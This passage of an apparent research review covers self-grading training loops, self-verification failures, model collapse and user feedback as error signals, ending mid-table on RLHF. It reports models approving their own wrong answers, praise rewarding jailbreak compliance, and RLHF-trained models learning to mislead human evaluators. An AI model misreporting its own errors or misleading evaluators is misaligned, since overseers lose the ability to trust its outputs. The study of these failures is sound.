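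The researchers repeated the experiment with people under time pressure. Workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers, and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and another worker later replaced this with a correct explanation from the model. Refining the data improved the model in both rounds, while DPO levelled off. However, time pressure is an imperfect substitute for work beyond the labellers' ability, and the method trains the model to generate better answers, not to get better at detecting mistakes.

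Workers accepted fewer of the model's answers in the second round than in the first. The new answers may not have been much better than the ones already in the data, or they may have become too complex for the workers to judge in the time they had. More rounds would achieve little in the first case, while more time or more skilled labellers could help in the second.

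## Simulated deployments and loops in which the system grades itself

Many products have neither an answer key nor experts to label each day's outputs, so a developer could let the model grade its own work or use the user's reaction as the grade. Both kinds of grades are sometimes wrong, and if the developer retrains the model on them every night, the errors affect the next day's model.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated such a loop for up to a year with several judges. The study shows how a detector's mistakes compound when a model learns from its verdicts, but it doesn't test whether the detector improves. It is a single-author preprint, the models are very small, and programs simulate all the users.

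### Nightly retraining in a simulated shop

The main experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It acts as a shopping agent in WebShop, a simulated online store with 1,000 products. The agent reads a request, searches and browses, and each attempt ends with a purchase or after 15 steps. The store scores a purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the request, and Kongsilp counts any attempt below 0.5 as a failure. One simulated day goes as follows:

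1. **Work.** The agent attempts 30 tasks.
2. **React.** After each attempt, the simulated user says something or stays silent.
3. **Judge.** A judge decides which attempts become lessons. When it rejects an attempt, the agent gets one retry, and a successful retry becomes a lesson too.
4. **Train.** At night, the system fine-tunes the agent on the new lessons and the most recent old ones. This changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaves the base model as it was.
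5. **Test.** The agent takes an exam of 50 held-out tasks. Its score is the average reward on a scale from 0 to 100.

Kongsilp calls each run of this cycle a "life" and ran 127 of them in five experiments. The first experiment compared judges over 14 days, with five lives per judge. The agent started at about 13 points.

| Who decides what the agent learns | Score on day 7 | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
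| The store's true score | 62 | 63 |
| A fixed rule that never misreads the user's verdict | – | 42 |
| The agent, without the user's words | 55 | 27 |
| The agent, with the user's words | 45 | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | – | 14 |

The true score is an upper bound, since a deployed system wouldn't have it. Agents that judged themselves learned almost as fast at first and then lost most of what they had gained. All nine self-judging lives that completed the two weeks scored lower on day 14 than on day 7. By day 14, agents that judged themselves without the user's words were no longer reliably better than agents that had never trained.

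More time didn't help. In five year-long lives, agents that judged themselves using the user's words peaked at about 52 points around day 6, had fallen back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three of them at zero. An agent that learned from the true score stayed between 55 and 64 for the rest of the year. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, including two that froze earlier adapters to protect old learning, but even the best design lost more than a quarter of its peak score.

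The cause of this decline is less certain. Bad lessons may have caused it, since between 17% and 47% of the self-judged lessons were failures that the agent had accepted. But self-judging lives with more failed lessons didn't clearly end lower. The self-judging lives also had retries, which produced extra training data that taught the agent to prefer the retry to the first attempt. The lives that learned from the true score had no retries. Kongsilp didn't run a self-judging agent without retries, so they may explain some of the gap between the two groups.

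### What the agent learned

Nearly all of the rise from 13 to 62 points came from the agent learning to complete a purchase. Before training, it bought something on only 19% of the exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. When it did buy, the average reward was 67 out of 100, which gives an overall score of about 13. After two weeks of learning from the true score, it bought something on 99% of the tasks. Its purchases were slightly worse, with an average reward of 63, so the overall score was about 62.

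Likewise, an agent that "collapsed" had mostly stopped buying. In the 12 lives that ended the two weeks at 3 points or below, the agent bought something on 4% of the tasks.

Such a simple skill may be unusually easy to teach and to destroy. The fixed rule in the table accepted between zero and seven attempts per life, none of them failures. Three of its five lives still reached 54 to 61 points. An ability that takes thousands of examples to learn might not disappear after one bad night. Kongsilp acknowledges that the results may not apply to tasks that require subtler skills.

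### Reading the user's reaction

A model that grades itself can change its own standards as it trains. To avoid this, Kongsilp built a separate detector and froze its weights. The detector, also a 0.6-billion-parameter model, receives the user's request and what the user did and said next, but not the agent's work. It can approve the attempt, reject it or mark the reaction as unclear, in which case the agent learns nothing from the attempt.

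There were three versions. The plain users in the table below respond to each outcome with one fixed kind of sentence. The realistic users have different personalities and may also thank the agent for a failure, complain politely or move on without comment.

| Reader of reactions | How it learned and decides | Users | Scores of the five lives on day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Satisfaction labels from one dataset; gives one score | Plain | Four at 34–59, one at 6 |
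| Version 2 | Labels from a much larger model; gives one score | Realistic | 55 and 57, three at 0–3 |
| Version 3 | Labels from the same larger model; first asks whether the reaction is a clear verdict, then gives a score | Realistic | Four at 53–60, one at 0 |

The three lives that collapsed with version 2 failed on the first night. In one case, a user asked for loafers under $60, and the agent bought nothing. The user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this the top score with 92% confidence, and the failed attempt became a lesson. Each of the three agents learned that night from one to three attempts in which the user politely gave up. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 points the next day and never recovered.

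A rough calculation shows why this could happen so quickly. An untrained agent buys nothing in about 80% of its attempts, or 24 out of 30. The simulated user gives up in half of those cases, so there are about 12 give-ups on the first day. On recorded reactions, version 2 mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for approval, which would mean about two bad lessons on the first night, when good lessons were also rare. Version 3's error rate was 1.0%, which would mean roughly a one-in-eight chance of a bad lesson that night. Still, one of version 3's five lives collapsed after learning from a single give-up.

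The shop wasn't a fully independent test of version 3, because Kongsilp designed that version after seeing version 2 fail, and its labelling guide includes an example that is almost word for word the reply about the loafers. A more capable reader wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. When the larger, 32-billion-parameter model that supplied the labels read sarcastic and politely unhappy reactions it had written itself, it mistook about half of them for approval.

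### How accepted failures compound

A judge with fixed accuracy can give an agent better or worse lessons depending on how good the agent already is. Suppose a share *s* of the agent's attempts succeed, and the judge accepts a share *a* of the successes and a share *m* of the failures. The share of failures among the lessons is then

*m*(1 − *s*) / (*m*(1 − *s*) + *as*)

If the judge accepts 60% of successes and 5% of failures, the formula gives these values:

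| Attempts that succeed (illustration) | Lessons that are failures |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 5% | 61% |
| 0% | 100% |

An agent that improves gets cleaner lessons, which help it improve further, while one that gets worse learns from more failures and gets worse still. This may be why the lives with version 2 split into two groups, one near the top and one near zero. In the three collapsed lives, 96% to 100% of all lessons were failures.

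Across 97 two-week lives in the shop, the share of failed lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score, where −1 would mean that lives with more failed lessons always scored lower. This strong relationship is partly circular, because an agent that has already collapsed can only supply failures. The lives that learned from the true score also strengthen the correlation, since they had no failed lessons and all ended at 60 to 63 points. Without them, it is −0.61.

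The first night is better evidence about cause and effect, since all the agents started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used a reader of reactions, seven included a failed attempt in their first night's lessons, and six of those ended the two weeks at 3 points or below. Of the other 13, one never received lessons and ended at 6 points, and the other 12 ended at 28 or above.

### Correct lessons that were too few

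Version 3 excluded most failures, but it also excluded many successes. It recognised 59% of plain acceptances such as "OK, that works", compared with 70% for version 2, and many satisfied users simply moved on to their next request. As a result, the agents learned from only 10% to 13% of their successful attempts. They got about two lessons a day, while agents that learned from the true score got 20 or 21.

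When Kongsilp extended the experiment to 60 days, the four successful lives' scores fell from 53–60 on day 14 to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60. By then they were no better than self-judging agents, although only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures. Agents that learned from the true score still averaged 62.

Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open. Scarcity alone doesn't clearly explain it, because the agents with version 1 had even fewer lessons and mostly kept their gains for two weeks. The agent may also have learned a few old purchases too closely, because each night's training reuses the 150 most recent examples, which come from about 40 to 50 lessons. At two lessons a day, the agent trains on the same purchase for about three weeks, compared with two or three nights at 20 a day. Kongsilp suggests limiting an agent with the true score to two lessons a day to test whether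 even perfect labels lead to a decline when they are this rare.

### Customers who couldn't see the result

The users in the shop always knew whether a purchase was right. Kongsilp tested what happens when users don't know by moving the agents to τ²-bench, a customer service simulation in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, played the customer and could see only the conversation. Success on the benchmark depends mainly on the final state of the database.

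In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer wrote "C'est parfait. Merci pour votre aide. That is all I needed." Version 3 approved with 99% confidence. It correctly judged the thanks to be sincere, but the customer was wrong about what had happened.

Over 30 days, 80% of the conversations that version 3 accepted were failures. The table shows the share of exam tasks that agents with 1.7 billion parameters completed before and after the 30 days. The agents practised on airline and retail tasks but not telecom tasks.

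| Source of the lessons | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| Customer's reaction | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |

The airline results differ most clearly. The others are harder to interpret because each row averages only three lives, and Kongsilp treats changes of less than about 10 points as noise. The experiment also lacked a comparison with an agent that didn't train.

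Learning from the true outcome also lowered the overall score, from 23% to 13%, even though every lesson was correct. About three-quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks, where the small models succeeded most often, so the training may have improved performance on those tasks at the expense of other skills, which is a form of forgetting.

The smaller agents, with 0.6 billion parameters, accepted just as large a share of failures but didn't collapse. Kongsilp attributes this to their learning from only about two conversations a day.

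Users' reactions show whether they are satisfied, which is evidence about errors only when they can check the result. Interpreting those reactions more accurately therefore could not have prevented the system from learning the wrong lessons here. The simulation doesn't show how often real users thank a system for a failure they can't see.

### Errors that survive repeated checking

A detector's mistakes can also persist without retraining. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied six models that answer questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then judged its own answer in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, so their recall for errors was 29%.

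The models were especially lenient toward their own errors. Jin and colleagues also had every model judge wrong answers from all the others, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. Even when a model that had been wrong answered the question again without seeing its original answer, it repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases.

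The researchers then ran a loop of five turns. In each turn, the model judged its current answer, and the next prompt included the verdict and explanation and asked for a new answer. The model's weights never changed. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the answers that were wrong at the start were still wrong at the end, and the model judged them correct. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct. Overall accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

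By the last turn, the model had approved a wrong answer at least once in 87.7% of the cases that began with one. That cumulative figure cannot fall as turns are added, so the small share of corrected answers is more informative. The drop in accuracy may partly reflect the wording of the prompt, which called for a "corrected answer" even when the model had judged the answer correct.

Jin and colleagues also tested a more demanding check, which they call MirageCheck. It applies only to answers that the model has already accepted:

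1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer.
2. Without the image, it compares the two answers and writes a neutral question about what would tell them apart.
3. In a fresh session, it answers that question from the image alone, without seeing either of the two answers.
4. In another session, it decides which of the two answers the observation supports, without knowing which came first. The original answer stays accepted only if the observation supports it.

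With this check in the loop, the model approved a wrong answer at some point in 42.7% of the initially wrong cases, down from 87.7%. Final accuracy was 41.3%, almost the same as at the start, so better detection prevented the decline but produced hardly any net correction. The check also took about nine model calls per answer in the tests where the researchers counted them. A majority vote over nine ordinary verdicts left far more errors undetected.

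These failure rates probably don't apply to images in general. In a comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on everyday ones. But the loop shows that if a developer retrained a model on the answers it had approved, many of the training examples would be errors that the model had already failed to notice several times.

### Loops that improved

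Other researchers have reported lasting gains from training models on their own output. Their loops differ mainly in how they select which outputs to train on.

#### Filtering with a program

The clearest gains came from a loop with a reliable outside check. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, attempted 1,000 planning tasks in each of three domains: Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks), Rovers (directing robots on Mars) and Sokoban (pushing boxes through a maze). A program checked every plan and discarded the invalid ones. For each task, the researchers kept the shortest valid plan from the current or earlier versions of the model, then fine-tuned the next version on these plans.

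After five rounds, the number of solved tasks had roughly tripled in Blocksworld and Sokoban and increased fivefold in Rovers. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Later versions also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, most of the original model's plans had up to 20 steps, while many of the fifth version's had up to 35.

The test tasks were the same as the training tasks, so a later version may do well partly because it trained on its predecessors' solutions. But some version had to find each solution first, and the checker supplied no plans of its own.

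With a perfect checker, *m* is zero in the formula for failed lessons, so every lesson is correct even if the model fails at most tasks. The planning model could therefore start from a low success rate without the risk that the shopping agents faced.

Corrêa and colleagues intend the checker as a stand-in for users, who they argue are more likely to share an output publicly if it is correct. They also prove that fine-tuning only on accepted outputs is a special case of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. REINFORCE updates a model in the direction

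average of (*R* × the change that makes the output more likely)

where *R* is the reward for each output. If *R* is 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for rejected ones, the rejected ones drop out, and what remains is ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted ones. The filter therefore acts as a reward, even if nobody designed it as one. Corrêa and colleagues warn that a reward arising from users' choices could conflict with a model's safety training. In the customer-service simulation, the agent was in effect rewarded for whatever made customers say thank you.

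#### Filtering with the model's own verdicts

In the puzzle experiments by Qi and colleagues described earlier, Gemma 3 4B improved when trained on data filtered only by its own judgments, though less than with an answer key.

The benefit depended on the model's initial ability. A version with 1 billion parameters started at 7.8% and reached 8.4% with the strictest filter, while looser filters made it worse. When it revised its answers using its own feedback, it often turned correct solutions into incorrect ones. But Qi and colleagues found that a filter can also be too strict, because very high thresholds left too little training data. The same trade-off applied to version 3 in the shop.

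The gains were also smaller outside the puzzles. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on 20,000 problems from a general reasoning dataset, some without answers a program could check. It then improved by 1.6 points on a set of competition mathematics and not at all on grade-school mathematics. On the puzzles, training made the model more likely to be right on a single try but hardly changed how often at least one of 32 tries was right, so it seems to have learned to favour solutions it could already find.

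Qi and colleagues ran at most three self-labelled rounds, which is too few to rule out a later decline. The self-judging shopping agents were also improving after three nights, and their decline became clear only in the second week, though other models and tasks may behave differently.

#### Filtering by consistency

Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, ran up to 20 rounds without a collapse. Their model, Gemma 4 E2B, received no questions or answers from people, only topic names such as "Abstract Algebra". One round works as follows:

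1. The model writes a question on a topic, with its reasoning and an answer.
2. It solves the question again without seeing that answer, and once more after rewording the question. The system discards the question unless all the answers match.
3. The current model attempts the question several times. If it gives the expected answer every time, the system discards the question as too easy.
4. A copy of the model, called the teacher, sees the question with the generated reasoning and answer. The model being trained, the student, sees only the question and learns to match the teacher's word-by-word predictions.
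5. After each update, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.

The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, when the model answers without writing out its reasoning first.

| Rounds | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 43.1% |
| 7 | 47.7% |
| 12 | 46.2% |
| 20 | 46.2% |

Accuracy stopped improving after the seventh round, but it did not collapse. One likely reason it held up is that the teacher uses the generated answer only as a hint and can still rely on its own knowledge when the hint is wrong. To test this, Sick and colleagues turned off both filters and replaced 75% of the answers with wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points, compared with 5.7 points when they fine-tuned the model directly on the same answers. The results also depended on the teacher changing slowly. When it copied the student's weights after every update,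 accuracy reached only 38.1%.

The shopping agents had neither protection because they trained directly on the attempts the judge accepted. The damage therefore depends on how training uses missed errors, as well as on how often the detector misses an error.

These results provide little evidence about error detection. The filter in step 2 tests whether the model is consistent, so an error that the model makes every time passes. Sick and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the filter to become more reliable as the model improves, but their experiments measure the quality of the model's answers, not the reliability of the filter. They also used a test with an answer key to determine that seven rounds were best, and they leave to future work how to tell when to stop without an answer key.

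The gain may also come more from better use of existing knowledge than from new knowledge. The original model already scored 69.9% on MMLU when it could write out its reasoning, and training raised this only to 71.1%. But on grade-school mathematics, the gain with written reasoning was larger, from 72.7% to 80.9%.

### Model collapse

Training a model on its own output carries another risk, even when few of the outputs are wrong. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov, Yarin Gal and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models deteriorate when each generation trains on text from the previous one, an effect they called model collapse. Rare kinds of content disappear first, because each generation learns from a limited sample. For example, if one kind of answer makes up 1% of a model's output, a random sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of containing none of it. In that case, the next model has no examples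 of it to learn from.

Model collapse is a gradual loss that doesn't require a detector to make any particular mistake, whereas one to three wrong lessons were enough to ruin the shopping agents on the first night. The slower decline of the self-judging agents could involve both processes. Kongsilp considers that decline consistent with earlier findings on model collapse but didn't test for collapse.

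The original work on model collapse assumed that nobody selects which outputs the next model learns from. Corrêa and colleagues argue that selection might delay or prevent collapse, and they kept valid plans from all earlier versions partly for this reason. Their model didn't collapse in five rounds, but they say it is unknown whether selection prevents collapse entirely. Selection can also remove variety, since a filter that keeps only the shortest plan for each task discards every other valid plan.

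### Storing corrections without retraining

A developer can avoid some of these risks by not updating the model's weights. In *Learning on the Job*, the agent improved by looking up verdicts on its past attempts and later corrections in an external memory. The verdicts must still be correct, since a failure stored as a success can mislead the agent whenever it retrieves that entry for a similar task.

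Deleting such an entry is easy, though, whereas to undo a bad lesson in the weights, the developer has to notice the damage and restore an earlier version. In the shop simulation, the morning exam revealed some of the collapses after a single night, but the loop had no rule for restoring the previous day's adapter, so the agents kept training on their own failures.

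## Studies of user reactions as reports of error

Real users respond to answers by asking again, complaining, saying thanks or leaving, whereas simulated customers follow rules that a researcher wrote. A developer can log millions of real users' reactions without paying anyone to label an answer. How useful these reactions are for detecting errors depends on how often users notice an error and say so, and on how reliably a program can recognise the complaint.

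### A chatbot that asked what it should have said

An early attempt to build a loop from conversation alone was the "self-feeding chatbot" of Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*. It was much simpler than today's systems and picked its replies from about 128,000 stored sentences. The loop worked as follows:

1. The researchers trained the bot on conversations between people. They also trained a satisfaction classifier on 1,000 examples in which crowdworkers had rated the bot's replies.
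2. During a chat, the classifier read the person's reaction to the bot's last message and estimated whether the person was satisfied.
3. If so, the person's message became a new example for the bot to imitate.
4. If not, the bot asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" It later trained on predicting the answer.
5. From time to time, the researchers retrained the bot on all the data.

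The researchers tested how often the bot picked the right reply from 20 options. A bot that started with 20,000 examples of human conversation improved from 30.3% to 39.7% after training on 60,000 messages it imitated and 60,000 answers to its question. A bot that started with 131,000 examples improved only from 44.7% to 46.3%. Answers to the question were about three times as useful per example as imitated messages, probably because each one addressed a mistake. Training on the bot's own replies lowered accuracy, even when the classifier had judged the person satisfied with them.

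The researchers also compared ways of noticing that a reply had gone wrong:

| Sign of a bad reply | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The bot's low confidence in its reply | 99% | 39% |
| The same, with precision of at least 50% | 4% | 50% |
| A list of typical complaints | 27% | 91% |
| Classifier trained on 1,000 ratings | 84% | 84% |
| Classifier trained on 40,000 ratings | 84% | 96% |

The person's reaction was a much better guide to bad replies than the bot's own uncertainty, which was almost useless. With forty times as many ratings, the classifier's flags became more reliable, but it didn't catch more bad replies. The test was fairly easy, because Hancock and colleagues left out replies rated 2 out of 5, which were neither clearly bad nor acceptable. They also defined a bad reply as one that the person disliked. That is reasonable for small talk, but a person can like a false answer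 to a factual question.

### Unhelpful and hostile users

Unlike crowdworkers, who are paid to cooperate, members of the public may ignore a request for feedback or deliberately give false feedback. Meta had to plan for this when it put a chatbot with 175 billion parameters on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons that included "Nonsensical / Incorrect", so even these explicit labels didn't separate false statements from meaningless ones.

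In a controlled study with crowdworkers, the researchers compared several kinds of feedback. The share of good replies from one smaller model rose from 49.3% to 51.3% with free-text comments, and to 55.5% with the better of two methods for learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It reached 56.7% when people identified the part of the system that had failed, such as the search query, and supplied a better output for it. Combining these corrections with the ratings raised the share to 59.1%.

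To deal with hostile users, whom the researchers call trolls, they looked for labels that disagreed with the predictions of a model trained on other examples. They could discard single suspicious examples or also take into account how suspicious a user's other contributions were. The table shows error rates after training on a benchmark named SafetyMix:

| Filter | Helpful users only | Half trolls |
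|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 5% | 19% |
| Remove suspicious users and examples | 5% | 12% |
| Remove every troll, using the true list | 4% | 8% |

Trolls tend to give false feedback repeatedly, so a filter can identify them from their record. However, the filter could also discard reports from a specialist who notices errors that everyone else overlooks, since those labels would disagree with the predictions too. A benchmark of helpers and trolls can't show how often that would happen.

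### Finding feedback in chat logs

Most users never click a feedback button, so researchers now search conversations for implicit feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted this feedback into five types in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. They then read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chats with 25 models, and kept 223 after removing offensive and non-English ones.

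| What the user does | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Thanks or praises the model | "Thank you!" | 9 |

About a third of the conversations contained at least one case. Users explicitly told the model that it was wrong in only 31 of the 101 cases. Rephrasing and requests for clarification are weaker evidence of an error, because the original question may have been vague or the answer merely too short.

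A new request doesn't count as feedback, but the two can be hard to tell apart. One user asked a model how it worked, received a general answer, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The researchers classified this as a new request, but their extraction program classified it as a request for clarification. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) count a request to label the y-axis of a plot as feedback, since the first plot evidently lacked a label.

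They labelled every user turn after the first in a small set of conversations. In 34 random conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats with GPT models, 30 of the 34 second turns contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 turns from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25, but those conversations came from the set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, so these figures overstate how common feedback is. In both collections, most of the feedback was negative.

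Programs still miss much of this feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the open model Mixtral a description of the five types and prompted it to mark the relevant passages. It marked 134, of which 58 were right, for a precision of 43% and a recall of about 58%. Having the model rate its confidence didn't help, because it gave the top score to over 96% of the passages it marked. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini with a more detailed prompt and got 61% precision and 36% recall on their fully labelled conversations.

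These figures describe how well a program finds feedback, not errors. If users complain about half of a system's errors and the program recognises 36% of the complaints, the developer learns of only 18% of the errors. Users may complain about fewer than half. In 100 conversations from the self-feeding chatbot's data, earlier researchers had marked 48 errors, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues report only 11 cases of feedback. They expect users to give more feedback as models get better at conversation, though that wouldn't help with errors users don't notice.

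### The case that feedback is too noisy

Even correctly identified feedback may be a poor guide to quality. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many of these prompts came from users who were trying to get around a model's safety rules and praised it when it complied. A detector that learned to treat praise as proof of a good answer would therefore approve some harmful answers. Thanks can also be mere politeness, as in the simulated shop.

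Don-Yehiya and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning three models on about 8,400 praised answers improved them. A person preferred their answers to the original models' answers in 69% to 82% of comparisons. But the original models had no training in conversation. When the researchers trained the largest model on randomly chosen chats instead, GPT-4 preferred it to the original in 75% of cases, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised answers. Most of the gain therefore came from training on chats of any kind.

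Liu and colleagues looked mainly at complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 prompts, then trained smaller models on these answers. Some prompts were random, while others had drawn a complaint. In one version, GPT-4o-mini also saw the complaint. The table shows results for the model Vicuna-7B with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 fairly simple questions, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests.

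| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Favour praised answers, avoid criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers that take the complaint into account | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints gave the best result on the simple questions and the worst on the complex ones. The drop was larger for another model, Mistral-7B, which scored 56.2 on WildBench with random prompts and 31.8 with answers that took complaints into account. The researchers suggest one possible reason: WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, while a model trained on complaints learns to guess at unstated wishes.

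This is evidence against training a generator on complaints indiscriminately, but it doesn't show that complaints fail to identify errors. GPT-4 assigned all of the scores.

### Repairs that model judges undervalue

The scoring is the target of Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that feedback helps models repair errors they can't find alone, and that model judges fail to recognise the repairs. To test this, they created errors whose corrections they knew:

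1. They took 500 difficult questions, mostly on programming and mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model, which they assumed to be right.
2. A model inserted one small error into each answer. It did this in four ways, which gave 2,000 faulty answers: swapping cause and effect, deleting an essential detail, replacing a name or number, and reversing a logical condition.
3. The same model wrote a short complaint of the kind a user might type, which explained how to fix the error.
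4. Gemini 3 Flash, the model that had inserted the errors, and the smaller Qwen3-8B each revised the faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it.
5. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the error.

People checked 64 of the altered answers and confirmed that 92% were now wrong. The researchers also repeated the comparison with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

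| Share of problems fixed | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Another passage of the paper gives somewhat lower figures for Qwen3-8B on inserted errors, 42.7% and 77.9%, with a similar gain.

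A model predictably fixes more errors when a user's complaint tells it the answer. Complaints that said only that something was wrong, such as "Nope", were a more informative test. They raised the success rate by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen, compared with 9 and 32 for the full complaint. Learning that an error existed therefore accounted for about a third of the benefit, and the rest came from what the user said about it. The paper's title overstates the result for Gemini, the stronger model, which fixed 86% of the inserted errors without help.

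The researchers then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it chose the one made without the complaint in 37.8% of pairs and the one made with it in 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties. That preference could be reasonable when both revisions had fixed the error, so the researchers also looked separately at pairs where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed it. A good judge should always prefer the repaired answer in these pairs.

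| Judge preferred the repaired answer | Inserted errors | Real complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions by Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Revisions by Qwen3-8B | 80.8% | 54.0% |

The judge could usually detect the inserted errors when nothing else differed, preferring the original answer to the altered one in more than 96% of cases. But revisions made without a complaint more often changed the tone or layout, and these changes seem to have made the judge more likely to miss the remaining error.

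Models were also worse at judging repairs to errors they had failed to fix themselves. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right one of two Qwen revisions in 87.7% of cases when it had fixed the same error without help, but in only 72.2% when it had needed the complaint to fix it. A model that grades itself in a feedback loop is therefore likely to miss many of the errors for which outside reports would be most useful.

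The results from real conversations are less certain, partly because the automatic check for repairs agreed less with human annotators there. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.24 on real complaints, compared with 0.81 on inserted errors. The check also measures whether the revision addressed the complaint, and users sometimes complain about correct answers, so passing it doesn't always mean an error was fixed.

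Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, so their study doesn't refute the training results of Liu and colleagues, though it gives a good reason to distrust the scores. Both findings could be true, because a complaint can help a model repair the answer it refers to, while training on thousands of complaints teaches the model to apply one user's wishes to other people's questions.

### Separating corrections from preferences

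Many complaints are about preferences. A user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan, which doesn't mean the first recipe was wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort the real feedback they collected, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

A single message can also contain several kinds of feedback. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, propose a method named SLIFT that splits each message into parts and compares each part with the original request. The test is whether an answer could leave the part out and still fully meet the request:

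- **Fix:** every valid answer must meet this requirement, such as getting a fact right or keeping to a length the user had asked for.
- **Spec:** some valid answers have this feature and others don't. An example is explaining an idea with a kitchen analogy.
- **Null:** this part gives the model nothing reliable to learn for the original task, for example because it is an unrelated request for a poem.

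SLIFT trains two adapters on top of a fixed model. The first, the Generalist, learns from the Fix parts. The fixed model receives the request and the corrections, and predicts each next word of the logged answer. The Generalist learns to make similar predictions without being given the corrections, so the corrections become part of its normal behaviour. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the original model.

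The second adapter, the Specialist, learns from the Spec parts. It reads the request and the Generalist's answer and either keeps the answer or outputs what to add. A preference therefore affects an answer only when the Specialist predicts that it applies.

The researchers report strong results on two benchmarks of learning from feedback. The sorting is more useful for error detection, because Fix parts, unlike Spec parts, could serve as labels for wrong answers. But the fixed model does the sorting, so it must judge whether a user's correction is right. If a user confidently "corrects" a true statement and the model accepts the correction, it becomes a Fix. SLIFT also can't learn from errors that no user mentions.

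### Errors that evaluators approve

Unmentioned errors are a larger problem if training makes them harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with a reward model like the one behind CriticGPT.

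The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model based on Llama 2 read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model based on DeepSeek-Coder wrote a program. Both models had 7 billion parameters. For the questions, the researchers trained one version on ratings of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. They had too few ratings of programs, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

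They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers the models gave before and after this training. The evaluators had 3 minutes per question or 10 minutes per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know which model had produced each answer. The table shows how many wrong answers they approved, counting only problems that the models got wrong both before and after training.

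| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | All verdicts wrong, before | All verdicts wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
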